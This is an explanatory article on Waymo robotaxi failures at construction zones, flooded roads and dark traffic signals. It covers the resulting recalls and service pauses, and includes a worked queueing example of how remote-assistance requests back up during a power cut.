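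That leaves two explanations. Some closures may have differed from those in training, with cones arranged unusually or a sign in an unfamiliar place. Or the system may have had a small failure rate at ordinary closures from the start, which became visible only as the fleet drove more miles. The first is a distribution shift. The second can also be one, in the broad sense, if closures became more common in use than in training, but the policy would be no worse at any given closure than before. Waymo's statement that the autumn events arose in "unusual circumstances" supports the first explanation but doesn't confirm it.

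A record of every closure the cars encountered, with its date, layout and outcome, would help show whether the failures came from unfamiliar layouts or from general unreliability. If failures were concentrated in a few unfamiliar layouts, the obvious fix would be more training on those layouts. If they were spread evenly over ordinary closures, Waymo would need to make the system more reliable overall or keep its cars out of roadworks.

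Waymo can still collect such a record during the ban, because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but its public statement sets no maximum failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes in which the car neither enters a closure nor needs the specialist to keep it out. The passes would have to cover many different closures, since driving correctly past the same cones every night provides little evidence about how the car would handle other closures.

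## Flooded roads and a city-wide power cut

A storm or a power cut can change conditions for every robotaxi in a city within hours, whereas a closed freeway lane affects only the cars that reach it. Floods led Waymo to recall its driverless cars in spring 2026 and to suspend service in six cities. A few months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights.

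### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

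The system detected the water but failed to respond correctly. An alarm for unusual inputs might have flagged the flooded road, but the system already had the more specific information that the lane might be impassable. An alarm would have helped only if it had made the car stop, and engineers could have programmed the car to stop when the water detector was triggered.

The recall report leaves the cause field blank. One difficulty is that slowing down is the right response to most wet roads. If driving into impassable water is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane, a car should stop whenever the probability that the water is impassable exceeds 1%. It will then often stop for water that other drivers cross. This may have happened in Austin in early May, when a Waymo car blocked a street because of water on the road. Witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle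 swept away by Texas floodwaters* said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

### The interim remedy and the May storms

On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather-based limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation driving system (recall 26E026). The interim remedy makes cars less likely to encounter deep water, but the report mentions no change to what they do when they reach it.

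Weather-based limits also depend on warnings being issued before streets flood. In San Antonio, two flash flood warnings were in effect on the day of the accident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. In Atlanta on 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo uses these notices, among other signals, to prepare its fleet.

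An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded Atlanta road that day and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Both accounts can be true if the car stopped too late. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo car in Atlanta standing in water almost up to its headlights. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that another car got stuck three times with a passenger on board, and that her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

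At least one car therefore entered deep water after the interim remedy. It is unclear whether this happened on a fast road, the only kind the recall covers. If it happened on a slower street, the recall's definition of the problem was too narrow.

Waymo had already paused service in San Antonio in late April. On 21 May, it also paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and soon afterwards in Nashville, bringing the total to six cities. The company attributed the new pauses in Texas to forecasts of severe weather, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

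The recall still seems to lack a final remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. No such report appears to have become public by 4 December. For the June freeway recall, Waymo filed an amended report with a software fix within three weeks.

### Cars that stopped at the water

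On 18 November, a storm brought downtown San Francisco 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The company suspended its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., but by the mayor's count at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger's car stood in a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane.

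Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water that was spouting from manholes and had covered two lanes. The San Antonio car should have stopped too, but the Oak Street car blocked one of the only passable lanes. To avoid this, a car needs information about the water while it can still turn off or pull over.

### How the cars treat a dark traffic light

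On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

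Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stayed stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

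Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, someone retrieved the car by hand, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates how often dark signals held up the cars.

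City records show problems earlier in the day. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

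These cars had encountered dark traffic signals before, and each intersection may have been no harder than in earlier outages. The shift was that cars met dark signals more often, which caused problems mainly because they all relied on the same staff.

### A queue for remote help

In an invented example, 800 cars share ten remote operators, and each request takes an operator one minute. The operators can therefore answer ten requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request every 200 minutes, so the fleet sends four a minute. If the requests come at random times, fewer than one in 100 has to wait.

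Early in a power cut, the requests double to eight a minute. The average wait is still only about 12 seconds. Then they double again, so that each moving car sends a request every 50 minutes. The full fleet would send 16 a minute, six more than the operators can answer. A car that is waiting sends no new requests, so with n cars waiting, the queue changes each minute by about

(800 − n)/50 − 10.

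| Time since requests reached 16 a minute | Cars waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 54 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 135 | 14 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 210 | 21 minutes |
| Eventually | 300 | 30 minutes |

The queue stops growing only when 300 cars are standing still, because the other 500 then send just ten requests a minute. The first doubling adds seconds to the wait, but the next adds up to half an hour. Such a threshold would explain why Waymo noticed little trouble for five hours and then had a lot. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the threshold.

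Real queues can be harder to clear than this one. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo's actual staffing that evening isn't public. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The queue example mostly supports him, although the cars are designed to wait for an answer.

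### What Waymo changed after the power cut

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the illustration, suppose marking the region cuts requests back to one per car every 200 minutes. If Waymo does this after half an hour, the operators need about 21 minutes to clear the queue. If Waymo does it when an alert goes off at 20 waiting cars, less than four minutes after the surge begins, they need about three minutes.

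With fewer confirmations, however, the cars have to judge more dark intersections correctly by themselves. The change prepares them for another power cut, but a different emergency could produce a surge of other requests.

Waymo argues in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rule-making. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet. The city has some reason to distrust voluntary fixes, because during an emergency in June 2025 its dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the Waymo hotline without getting an effective response.

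### Warnings from outside and detection on the road

A forecast can keep a car in its depot, while a car that detects water for itself has very little time. At 40 mph, it covers 100 metres in under six seconds. But outside warnings can be late or wrong, and Waymo did not always act on them fully:

| Event | Warning from outside | Waymo's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, 20 December 2025 | Utility's repair estimates, which were too optimistic | Suspended service at 5:55 p.m. | Cars blocked streets |
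| San Francisco, 25 December 2025 | Flash flood warning | Paused service | Service resumed later |
| Atlanta, 20 May 2026 | None before the streets flooded | Paused service afterwards | A car got stuck in deep water |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Storm tracked for hours | Reduced the fleet, then paused service | At least five cars got stuck |

The repair estimates come from The Voice of San Francisco's account of the March hearing, and the report of the Christmas Day pause comes from KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

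False alarms also differ in how much they disrupt service. A car that stops for shallow water may block one lane for a few minutes, but a pause based on a wrong forecast stops service across a whole region for hours or days. If roads flood on one in four of the days for which forecasters predict flooding, three out of four pauses are unnecessary. Pausing is then worthwhile only if running the service on a flooded day is more than four times as bad as losing a day of service.

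Reports from other cars can provide some of the information that a forecast and a car's own sensors miss. The first car to reach a flooded street gets no warning, but it can warn the others. Waymo's alert for dark signals works this way by counting the cars' requests for help, which surged only at 5 p.m. An alert that counted dark signals could have gone off soon after noon, but it would also go off in small outages that the cars can handle.

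Five days after the November storm, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service on the basis of a forecast alone. The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city about expected rain and coastal flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the pause began in Thanksgiving week and that the company gave no date for resuming service.
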